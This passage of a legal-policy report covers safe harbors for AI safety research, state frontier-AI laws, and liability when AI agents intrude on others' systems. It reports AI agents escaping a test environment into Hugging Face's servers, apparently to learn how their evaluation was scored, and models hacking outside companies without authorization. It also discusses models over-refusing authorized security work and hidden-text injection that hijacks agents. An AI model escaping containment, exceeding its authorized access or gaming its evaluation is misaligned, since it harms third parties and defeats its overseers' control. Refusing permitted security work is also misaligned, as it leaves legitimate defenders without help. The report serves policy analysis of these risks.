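In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research. Developers' own programs have continued to separate the two. For example, OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software flaws, covers technical security vulnerabilities but excludes jailbreaks and other faults in a model's behavior.

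In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for some faults that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Researchers can apply to report, for example, hidden text that takes over a customer's AI agent and makes it leak private information. The attack must work at least half the time, which screens out flukes but also excludes less reliable attacks that could do harm at scale. Hidden text that works 1% of the time would succeed about 1,000 times if 100,000 agents read it.

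The program also accepts reports on ways to evade account bans, so the researcher in the chatbot example might be able to report the method they used to keep testing. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private contests on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Racial bias in a tool that ranks job applicants does not clearly fit any of the listed categories, though OpenAI may reward other faults that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The company did not mention legal protection when it announced the program.

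Anthropic similarly puts jailbreaks and harmful answers out of scope in a version of its bug bounty policy posted on HackerOne's site, and asks people to report them to a separate email address. It reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith, but says it will generally presume good faith if the tester follows the rules. Anthropic uses the same language in a version of its vulnerability disclosure policy.

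People who want permission to search for jailbreaks can apply to another program. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The program gives researchers a clear right to test but restricts what they can tell the public. It may suit someone who wants a reward, but it suits academics and journalists much less.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

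A developer that wants to protect both kinds of research can now adopt a standard text. HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026, alongside the one it has offered for conventional security research since 2022. HackerOne says it followed several recommendations, including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. New programs on its platform get the older safe harbor unless they opt out, but they must opt in to the one for AI.

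A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research as authorized. The statement's definition of such research covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias and harmful answers. It also omits the word "solely" from the Justice Department's definition, so researchers who hope to publish or earn a reward are less likely to be excluded. Testers may fall outside the definition if they withhold findings until the company pays, remove sensitive data, cause unnecessary damage or copy the system to build a competing product.

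HackerOne's definition requires the researcher to use the results primarily to make the AI system, or "those who use" it, safer or more secure. The user of a tenant-screening model is the landlord, but bias in the model harms the applicants, so a company could argue that a study of such bias falls outside the definition. The company would probably lose, because removing the bias arguably makes the system itself safer, but HackerOne could have prevented the argument by mentioning people whom the system affects.

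The company then makes three promises. It exempts the research, to a limited extent, from conflicting terms of service. It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical locks. If someone else takes legal action, it will help show that the research was in good faith. Together with the authorization, these promises cover all four parts of the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Their text does not include the promise not to report the researcher.

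HackerOne advises against making protection depend on accepting terms when a researcher submits a report, because that leaves it unclear whether earlier testing is protected. The statement requires no such acceptance, but it covers only research that someone has "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher who finds nothing wrong with a model may have no reason to report, and so may not meet this condition. Sending the company a short note about the test would be a sensible precaution.

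HackerOne also advises that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they cannot, they should look to best practices and standards. This is better for researchers than the discretion Anthropic reserved, but HackerOne does not say who should settle the dispute if the sides also disagree about the standards. Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral had such a disagreement in 2026, after Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's systems.

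HackerOne says that once protection applies to a piece of research, the company should not threaten to withdraw it because of a later disagreement. A company can still ask HackerOne to turn off the safe harbor from then on. Someone who tested while it was on but reported after the program closed might not be protected, because the statement covers only reports made while the program is active.

HackerOne's guidance to its customers includes rules against one-sided rulings and retroactive withdrawal, but the statement does not, so a company that adopts the statement does not expressly promise to follow them. But the statement also does not give the company the final word, so a judge would probably apply the definition independently.

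If someone else brings a claim against a researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. In practice this might mean a letter to a court, which could help a great deal in a dispute over authorization. But the company does not offer to pay for a lawyer or for damages.

Adopting the safe harbor does not expand the list of systems a program covers. Suppose a company's program lists its website and mobile app but not its chatbot. The safe harbor statement begins by covering AI systems "owned or controlled by us", which would include the chatbot, but its promise about technical locks refers to "the AI system in scope". It is safer for a researcher to assume the narrower phrase applies and ask the company before testing.

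HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, but customers do not have to adopt the safe harbor. Programs that adopt it display a badge, so researchers can check for the badge before they start testing.

HackerOne also gives companies a self-interested reason to join. Privacy laws may require a company to report a breach when an outsider accesses personal data without permission. Under some of these laws, the access may not count as a breach if the company had authorized the research. This could make companies more willing to invite testing, but the people whose data the researcher saw might never hear about it.

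### What a company's promise cannot do

The HackerOne statement includes almost none of the technical safe harbor. Its exemption from the terms of service gives a suspended researcher a good argument for getting the account back, but the company does not promise to keep the account open, hear an appeal or reinstate anyone. Automated filters will still flag the researcher's prompts. In a long study, researchers are more likely to lose access than to be sued, so the statement leaves out the protection that many researchers need most.

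A company also cannot give permission on behalf of others. Many businesses build chatbots on another company's model. If a bank runs its chatbot on OpenAI's model and adopts the statement, it can authorize tests of its own service, but OpenAI could still object to jailbreak prompts that reach the model. The bank also cannot waive the rights of a customer whose account details appear in an answer.

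When a company authorizes research on its own systems, a CFAA charge is harder to prove, but the authorization does not protect researchers from charges over content that is illegal to create or possess. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance for tests that could produce such content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors for them.

Finally, these promises are voluntary, so a company that regularly threatens researchers can decline to make one. The companies most likely to promise not to sue are probably those that were least likely to sue anyway, and researchers gain the least from their promises.

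## State laws on frontier AI and the tools defenders can use

Security professionals also use AI models to test other systems. A hospital might hire a security firm to try to break into its patient records, and the firm might ask a chatbot to write code that exploits a flaw it has found. Computer-crime law doesn't prevent this test because the hospital has agreed to it, but the model may still refuse because its developer cannot see the contract and a criminal could make the same request. Since September 2025, four states have enacted laws on the largest AI models, and some researchers' advocates worry that these laws give developers another reason to refuse such requests.

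### What the four laws require

All four states' laws apply to companies that build frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. None of the laws creates offenses or liability for researchers.

California acted first, passing the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, including a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping the control of its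 developer or user. The listed kind that matters for security testing is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it checks those measures before release. The company must follow its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these requirements. Under that act, a large developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety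 Measures Act* (2026).

Connecticut's law is much weaker. The frontier-model section of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. It does not require a safety framework, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists no such duty in its summary of the act. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

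| State | Published safety framework | Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | From January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | From January 1, 2028 |
| Connecticut | Not required | None | No |

Some provisions mention research, but they do little for the security firm testing the hospital. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research on AI models, so a university that trains a large model escapes the law's duties. The exemption does not give its staff a right to use a company's model. All four laws also say that a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation, which makes it easier for a company to let outsiders test the model before release. This provision does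 not cover the security firm, because it is using the model to test a hospital.

### From a legal duty to a refused request

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy group disclose.io, examines four laws and six pending measures from seven states. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses a frontier model.

The group thinks these laws could hinder defenders indirectly. If a state tells a developer to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the developer may write a safety framework and make its model's filters stricter to show that it is reducing the risk. The model may then refuse to help a defender who has permission to test a system.

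The statutes document the first step in this chain. California already requires the framework, and New York and Illinois soon will. Connecticut does not require it, although disclose.io lists it among the states that do.

disclose.io argues that the required frameworks lead companies to adopt stricter filters, though it labels this as an inference. It reasons that companies cannot wait for a disaster, so they comply by restricting the capabilities that could lead to one. The statutes partly support this, because a framework must cover how the company identifies "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them are obvious candidates, and defenders need both. But no state tells developers to refuse security requests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators,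 notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could comply by watching suspicious accounts closely or checking who its customers are.

AI models do refuse legitimate security work, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program because its safeguards get in the way of customers doing lawful security jobs. But disclose.io acknowledges that developers refused requests for help with hacking before any of these laws existed. It claims that the laws give existing filters "a legal rationale and a board-level audience". To measure that effect, someone would have to send the same authorized requests to comparable models before and after a law took effect, and account for other changes in the models. Only California's framework duty is in force so far, so it is early to look for a result.

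The duty to follow a published framework may matter more than the duty to write one. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its model will not write working exploits. If an employee quietly makes an exception for a hospital's testers, the company has broken its own framework and could face a penalty in New York. The company can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. No state penalizes a company for turning away a defender. A strict filter could therefore become harder to loosen once it is in the framework. The same rule could also help defenders if the company included an exception for verified testers from the start, because it would have to honor that exception.

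The catastrophic risks that developers must manage under these laws do not include risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. The laws therefore give developers no reason to refuse to explain a published flaw. This exclusion is less likely to cover code for exploiting a newly discovered flaw.

### Three ways to describe a cyberattack

How a law words the risk affects how easily a developer's lawyers could mistake authorized testing for what the developer must prevent. Suppose the security firm runs its test with an AI agent, a model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. The contract lists the hospital systems the agent may attack. The agent works overnight with nobody watching, gets into the patient records through an unpatched flaw, and knocks the appointment server offline for ten minutes.

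Nobody is hurt, so the test is far below the harm thresholds in every state. The state laws differ on whether it resembles a small version of the kind of event the developer has to plan for.

| Wording | Where it appears | Does the overnight test fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | Bills in Michigan (HB 4668) and Illinois (HB 3506) | Possibly; "cyberattack" has no definition, and human supervision makes no difference |
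| A cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Possibly; "cyberattack" has no definition, but close supervision would take the test out |
| The same, with "cyberattack" defined as unauthorized access that also impairs data or systems | Connecticut's law | No, as long as the agent stays within the contract |

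The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a bill still in committee in August 2026, has the broadest wording. A model "assists" even if a human tester makes every decision and only asks it to sort scan results. The hospital test fits the wording unless "cyberattack" implies a lack of permission. In ordinary speech it probably does, since few people would say a hospital had suffered a cyberattack when it had paid for the test. But the bill does not settle this, and security professionals talk about simulated attacks, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the ordinary meaning.

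Under California's wording, the firm could avoid the problem by having an employee approve each step. The overnight run is harder to classify. disclose.io argues that an autonomous scanner has no meaningful oversight while it is running, even on an authorized job. The firm could answer that it set the limits in advance, can stop the agent, and will read its logs in the morning. The California Legislature did not define meaningful oversight, so either reading is possible.

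The Connecticut General Assembly removed most of this doubt by defining "cyberattack". The definition requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and the access must impair the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. The agent impaired a system when it knocked the server offline, but it had permission to access that server, so the test is not a cyberattack. If the agent accessed and disrupted laboratory company computers that the contract did not list, it would meet both conditions.

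States that copy this definition would be adopting a narrow one. An intruder who copies a million patient records without changing them has not impaired their integrity or availability, so the theft is not a cyberattack under the definition, though it might still count as a risk under the law's separate reference to theft. The definition also depends on the meaning of "authorization," which courts have struggled with under the CFAA.

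A good definition keeps authorized tests out of the risks a developer must manage, but it is not a safe harbor, because the developer can still refuse to help with those tests. The developer's filter still receives only a request for exploit code. In Connecticut the definition currently does even less, because the state does not require developers to manage cyberattack risk. There it mainly helps determine which employees' warnings the law protects. Its main value to researchers is as a model for states whose laws do impose a risk-management framework.

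Since October 1, 2026, the Connecticut act has also required a company to disclose, before selling an AI subscription to a state resident, any limits it may impose because of the customer's conduct and whether it can cut off features at its discretion. A tester would at least learn of the risk before paying, though the company keeps that discretion.

### The lawmakers' case

Legislators wrote these laws with disasters in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that AI can find and exploit flaws by itself, which lets less skilled people attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois sponsor, described the aim as safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". A test of one hospital's records does not come close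 to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. disclose.io agrees that, read literally, the bills do not address ordinary security research.

California legislators had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They narrowed SB 53 repeatedly to meet objections, for instance by dropping a requirement for independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. If the laws mostly require what large developers were already doing, they probably add only a little pressure to refuse.

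A broad exception for research could also weaken the duty to prevent attacks. Someone planning to shut down a power grid would begin by scanning for weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, as a hired tester would. If a law required developers to help anyone who claimed to have permission to test a system, attackers would claim it too. Such an exception would need proof of permission and someone to check it.

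disclose.io asks for something milder. It wants each bill to state that nothing in it requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. Developers could still refuse. The group concedes that the bills already impose no such requirement, but thinks the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers security questions. That seems most useful in Illinois, the only one of the four states with mandatory audits. The word "monitor" carries the most risk, because a company might notice that a supposed tester had moved on to other targets only by watching the account.

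The group also asks legislators to copy Connecticut's reference to authorization. As of August 24, 2026, it saw chances for this in Michigan and in Massachusetts, where the two chambers were negotiating over a bill whose Senate version uses California's wording. A New Jersey bill doesn't mention cyberattacks, so the problem arises less directly there. Congress could make these state efforts moot by passing the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which would block states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. That bill has no provision on security research either.

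### Verified access for defenders

A developer that relies on the text of a request will always refuse some defenders and help some attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 requests for exploit code come from defenders and 50 from attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders refuses 45 harmful requests and 190 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that stops 98% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders refuses four more harmful requests and 285 more legitimate ones. The stricter filter may still be worthwhile if one of those four requests would have led to a catastrophe, but not if the attackers simply use another model. Real figures on wrongly refused requests would help settle this. In August 2026, disclose.io was still asking to hear from researchers whose authorized work had triggered a filter.

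Verification programs such as Anthropic's let a company relax the filter for only some customers. According to disclose.io, several developers voluntarily run programs for vetted researchers. The group wants them to publish their vetting criteria so that people without an institution behind them can qualify. Independent researchers have reason to worry about being excluded, because in Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' 2017 study, companies rarely gave them permission to test.

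Checking a person's identity or employer is also not enough, because a qualified professional can still attack a system without permission. A careful developer would therefore want to confirm that the tester has permission to test the target. It could ask for a letter from the system's owner, or ask the owner to place a code on the website to be tested. This would work for the hospital, which has a contract with one firm. It would work less well for someone testing a federal agency under a vulnerability disclosure policy, because those policies invite the general public and no official has approved that particular tester. The developer would have to accept the published policy as proof and trust the tester to stay within it.

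Federal guidance may eventually encourage such programs. NIST, the federal standards institute, has drafted guidance called AI 800-1 on managing the misuse of powerful models. According to disclose.io, the draft advises developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, offer good-faith safety researchers a safe harbor, and make special arrangements for outsiders they have vetted. The safe harbor seems meant for people who test the models, but the special arrangements might also cover defenders who use them. Although NIST's guidance is voluntary, a final version could influence what developers write in the frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require, because those frameworks must explain how a developer incorporates national standards. The comment period on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST had not published a final version by late August 2026.

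Until then, a defender without verified access can switch to a model with weaker filters, including one that anyone can download. The state laws allow this because they don't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, even capable ones. The defender may find fewer flaws with a less capable model, though. An attacker can make the same switch, and can also lie on an application or use a stolen account. Strict filters without a workable way to verify people are therefore likely to hinder honest testers more than determined criminals.

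## AI agents that enter other people's systems during tests

In the earlier hospital example, the security firm's AI agent might go beyond the systems listed in the firm's contract and enter the computers of a laboratory that handles the hospital's blood tests. The laboratory never agreed to a security test, and the hospital cannot agree on its behalf. This problem arose on a larger scale twice in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and in October a startup's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software.

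### Cathedral and Anthropic

Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, a security startup focused on military uses. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral told Anthropic that its agents had found ways into the company's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

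Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that it had first tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software and failed. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company "shut off their access the same day".

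The work took place under Anthropic's bug bounty program. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity, and Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both statements could be true, because a tester can follow professional customs and still break one company's rules.

### Where the rules left room for dispute

The two companies could disagree even about whether the program covered the systems Cathedral entered. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded systems run by a service provider or contractor, "even where under an Anthropic domain". In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure program on HackerOne's site and sent researchers to the bug bounty instead. The bounty rules posted that month don't exclude systems run by service providers or contractors. They require researchers to be testing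 "Anthropic's systems", which could mean computers that Anthropic runs or any system where it keeps its records.

One clause in the May rules gives Cathedral some support. Under it, Anthropic may pay $100, at its discretion, for flaws that third parties fix with its coordination, so it evidently expected some reports about other companies' software. But the clause does not clearly permit a break-in, because a researcher can find a flaw in their own copy of a program without entering anyone's account. Anthropic may also have changed the rules before October, or excluded vendors in a separate list of covered systems. If the 2025 exclusion still applied, Cathedral went outside the permitted scope once its agents entered a vendor's system, but if only the May text applied, it can reasonably argue that it did not.

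Even with clear permission from Anthropic, the vendors could still have objected. Anthropic cannot authorize attacks on a supplier's computers, and neither can the bank whose chatbot is built on OpenAI's model. A vendor with a qualifying loss could try to sue under the CFAA. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic told researchers to follow the vendors' own disclosure programs. But a vendor that invites people to test its software has not necessarily allowed them to open a customer's salary records. Testing the whole route from a flaw in the vendor's software to the customer's data may therefore require permission from both companies.

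*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the incident as exposing weaknesses in enterprise security, and Cathedral warned in its report that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even advanced organizations. Anthropic's account also suggests that its vendors were the easier way in, since the direct attempts failed. An attacker would not ask the company or its vendors for permission, so a rule that keeps researchers away from vendors could leave the weakest part of a company's defenses untested.

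There are practical reasons for such a rule, though. Under the May rules, testers must create accounts with a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne username in their requests, which helps Anthropic's staff tell testers from intruders. A vendor outside the program may not know what those markings mean. Its staff could spend a night responding to what looks like a real attack, and the test could disrupt service for its other customers.

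### What the agents read and whom Cathedral told

The May rules also allow testers who find a flaw to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. Testers must not deliberately read data or communications. If they do so by accident, they must report it and keep none of the data.

In one news account, Yildirim writes that the agents found "paths to" sensitive information, while in the other, Tangermann writes that they exploited flaws to access it. The difference matters because showing that an agent could have opened a folder of job offers may be enough to prove the flaw, and reading the offers probably goes beyond what the rules allow.

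The word "inadvertently" is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent can read hundreds of files before anyone checks its work, and Cathedral's staff may not have chosen any of them. If access is inadvertent whenever no person chose the file, the rule hardly restricts agents. It would make more sense to excuse the access only if the testers had told the agent to avoid private records and had taken reasonable steps to enforce that instruction.

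A tester also needs a record of what the agent did to report it in full, which Anthropic says Cathedral failed to do. But a complete log may contain salaries or messages that the agent read, and the May rules forbid keeping those. A log of only file names and times would largely avoid this conflict. Anthropic could have prevented some disputes by asking for such a log.

Publication could also cause conflict. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but its May rules bar them from telling the public or any third party that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing that they can. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report before publishing its own story. If Cathedral supplied the draft without that confirmation, it broke the rule. However, Anthropic alleged incomplete disclosure, and neither Yildirim nor Tangermann reports a complaint about the draft. The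 May rules also set no deadline for Anthropic's confirmation, so a researcher could wait indefinitely.

Both companies had an interest in how the public understood the incident. A successful break-in is good advertising for a security firm like Cathedral, which investors have valued at $1.4 billion and which works for at least three federal agencies. Anthropic had reason to present the intrusion as small. The May rules require testers to have the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws. Read literally, that would exclude almost any firm that hopes to win customers. Anthropic also has the final say on whether testers acted in good faith, so it would be judging its own critic.

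### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early coverage, including the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, mentioned two agents. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). METR thought their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

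The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without detection. Anthropic was thus responsible for unauthorized intrusions a few months before it accused Cathedral of breaking its rules. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May.

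### Why intent is a problem under the CFAA

The CFAA's main access provisions apply only to people who access a computer intentionally. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The CyberScoop article *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had directed the agents to hack anyone. The companies would almost certainly use that as their defense.

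Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". When employees commit crimes as part of their work and at least partly to benefit their employer, federal courts can attribute their intent to the company, but courts have no established way to attribute an AI agent's intent to anyone. Under the August 2026 appeals ruling on AI agents, prosecutors would still have to find a person who meant to get into the system.

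Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policies on good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

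Kajunju's argument is stronger for a company that runs many tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents escape in one of every 500 tests. A developer that runs 10,000 tests should expect about 20 escapes, and the chance of none is about two in a billion, so it can be practically certain that some agents will enter a stranger's computer. A small security firm that runs ten tests has only about a 2% chance of an escape. The large developer still does not know which test will go wrong or whose computer the agents will enter. A court might call running the tests anyway reckless, meaning that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Recklessness would not satisfy the CFAA, because even its offense of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access.

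The same limit applies to private lawsuits under the CFAA, because the person suing must show that the defendant violated the statute. Hugging Face would therefore face much the same difficulty as a prosecutor.

The intent requirement may protect developers better than it protects outside researchers. Cathedral intended its agents to enter Anthropic's systems. If Cathedral lacked permission, a good motive would be no defense in court, though the Justice Department might not prosecute under its charging policy. OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target, so it has a stronger defense even if it took less care.

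A company also faces less risk under the CFAA if it does not watch its agents closely. If the firm testing the hospital sees that its agent has entered the laboratory's computers and lets it continue, the access looks more intentional. If nobody checks until morning, the firm can say it did not know. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would need evidence that the firm avoided looking on purpose and was not just careless.

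### Negligence and consumer protection

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm, but does not have to prove a guilty mind. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), written by EFF staff, argues that long-established practices, such as stronger isolation of tests and better monitoring, could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or made it less serious. If that is right, Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. But courts in many states do not let strangers recover purely financial losses for negligence, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as such a loss.

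Under a negligence rule, the liability of the firm whose agent strays into the laboratory would depend on the firm's precautions. A firm that blocked every address outside the contract and kept someone available to stop the agent could show that it had been careful. One that gave the agent open access to the internet and left it running overnight would have a weak defense. Many firms would fall in between, and courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable care with an AI agent involves. A negligence rule would therefore be fairer to honest testers than a rule that ignores care, but at first they would not know clearly which precautions it required.

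Some of the people Johnson interviewed would rather see regulators act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, could define unauthorized hacking by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC would not have to prove intent, only that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Hugging Face is not an obvious consumer of OpenAI's evaluation, but the FTC could point to any harm to people who use the platform. The agency generally has no authority over nonprofits, so it could investigate a security firm whose agent entered another organization's system without permission, but usually not a university whose agent did the same.

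California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Because the allegation is about what OpenAI should have anticipated, the state may not need to show that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face. A court had probably not tested this theory by December 5, 19 days after the suit was filed, since defendants usually get several weeks to answer a complaint.

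If California wins, a smaller tester could face a similar claim if its agent enters someone else's system. After the Hugging Face incident and the others that followed, any tester would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. The tester would do better to show that its safeguards were adequate.

### New legislation

Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. Bailey told Johnson it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because such statutes aren't supposed to single out particular technologies.

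A new law could follow Ohm's comparison and make whoever runs an agent responsible for its acts, as if a person had committed them. Victims would no longer have to look for a human who intended the break-in, and companies would have a strong reason to contain their agents. But if the law were criminal, the firm testing the hospital could be guilty even if it had taken every sensible precaution and the agent had left the list because of a fault in the model. Many firms would presumably stop using agents for such work. A civil law would be less harsh, because the firm would have to pay for the damage but would not be treated as a criminal. Firms could then insure against the risk, if insurers were willing to cover it.

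Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want Congress to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. They are concerned with developers and deployers who run a test or task with "a high likelihood of causing harm". "Deployer" could include the firm testing the hospital. A careful firm should be safe under a risk-based standard, but Congress would have to make clear that attacking a computer does not by itself make a test unreasonable.

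| Approach | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A tester's agent in the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA as it stands | Hard to prove, because nobody chose the target | Probably no violation until staff notice and let the agent continue |
| Negligence | Good evidence of carelessness if EFF is right, but financial loss alone may not be enough | Depends on the tester's precautions |
| Consumer protection | Possible without proof of intent | Possible against a firm, though the FTC usually cannot reach a university |
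| New law that treats an agent's acts as its operator's | Liable | Liable despite precautions |
| New law against unreasonable risk | Probably liable if OpenAI omitted ordinary precautions | Probably not liable if the tester took them |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that frontier labs wanted liability shields, or antitrust waivers to coordinate on safety. Bessent opposed exempting them and said the best guarantee of safety was to make them "liable for what they build and generate". Uren describes the incidents as closer to foreseeable failures than to "AI magic". A shield for developers alone would be especially hard to defend, because it could let OpenAI escape liability for an intrusion while leaving an outside researcher liable for causing less damage.

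### One rule for developers and outsiders

The same rule might require different precautions from a developer and an outsider. OpenAI controlled the model, the test environment and the timing, so it could have postponed the evaluation until it was confident that the agents could not get out. Cathedral chose its target but may not have been able to tell from outside which systems were Anthropic's and which were a vendor's. It would be reasonable to expect stronger containment from OpenAI, and to expect Cathedral to stop and ask when its agents reached software that another company ran.

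Critics, hired testers, and developers whose tests go wrong could have more similar duties after an intrusion. Anthropic expected Cathedral to tell it everything the agents had done. The three companies that Anthropic's models hacked could reasonably expect the same from Anthropic, and so could Hugging Face from OpenAI. Whoever the intruder was, victims need that information to fix the flaws and warn anyone whose data the agents saw. A duty to share it would work only if the people running a test also had to monitor the test, since Anthropic could not have told the three companies about intrusions it had not noticed.

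## Testing whether a model can produce illegal images of children

No company can give anyone permission to make sexual images of children, whereas Anthropic could have given Cathedral permission to enter more of its systems. In the United States and Britain, making or possessing such images is generally a crime whatever the purpose. Someone who tests whether an AI model will produce them may therefore commit an offense if it does, even if they are a developer testing their own model on their own computers.

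The usual conditions for good faith don't solve this problem, because the first result of a test may already be illegal, however careful the tester was. A researcher looking for a data leak, by contrast, can stop at the first stranger's phone number and delete it. A court may also have little besides the tester's word to explain why the image exists.

### Federal law in the United States

The law depends partly on whether an image shows a real child. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford lawyer who studies the legal risks of this testing, writes that using a computer to make sexual images of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades (Stanford CIS, 2025).

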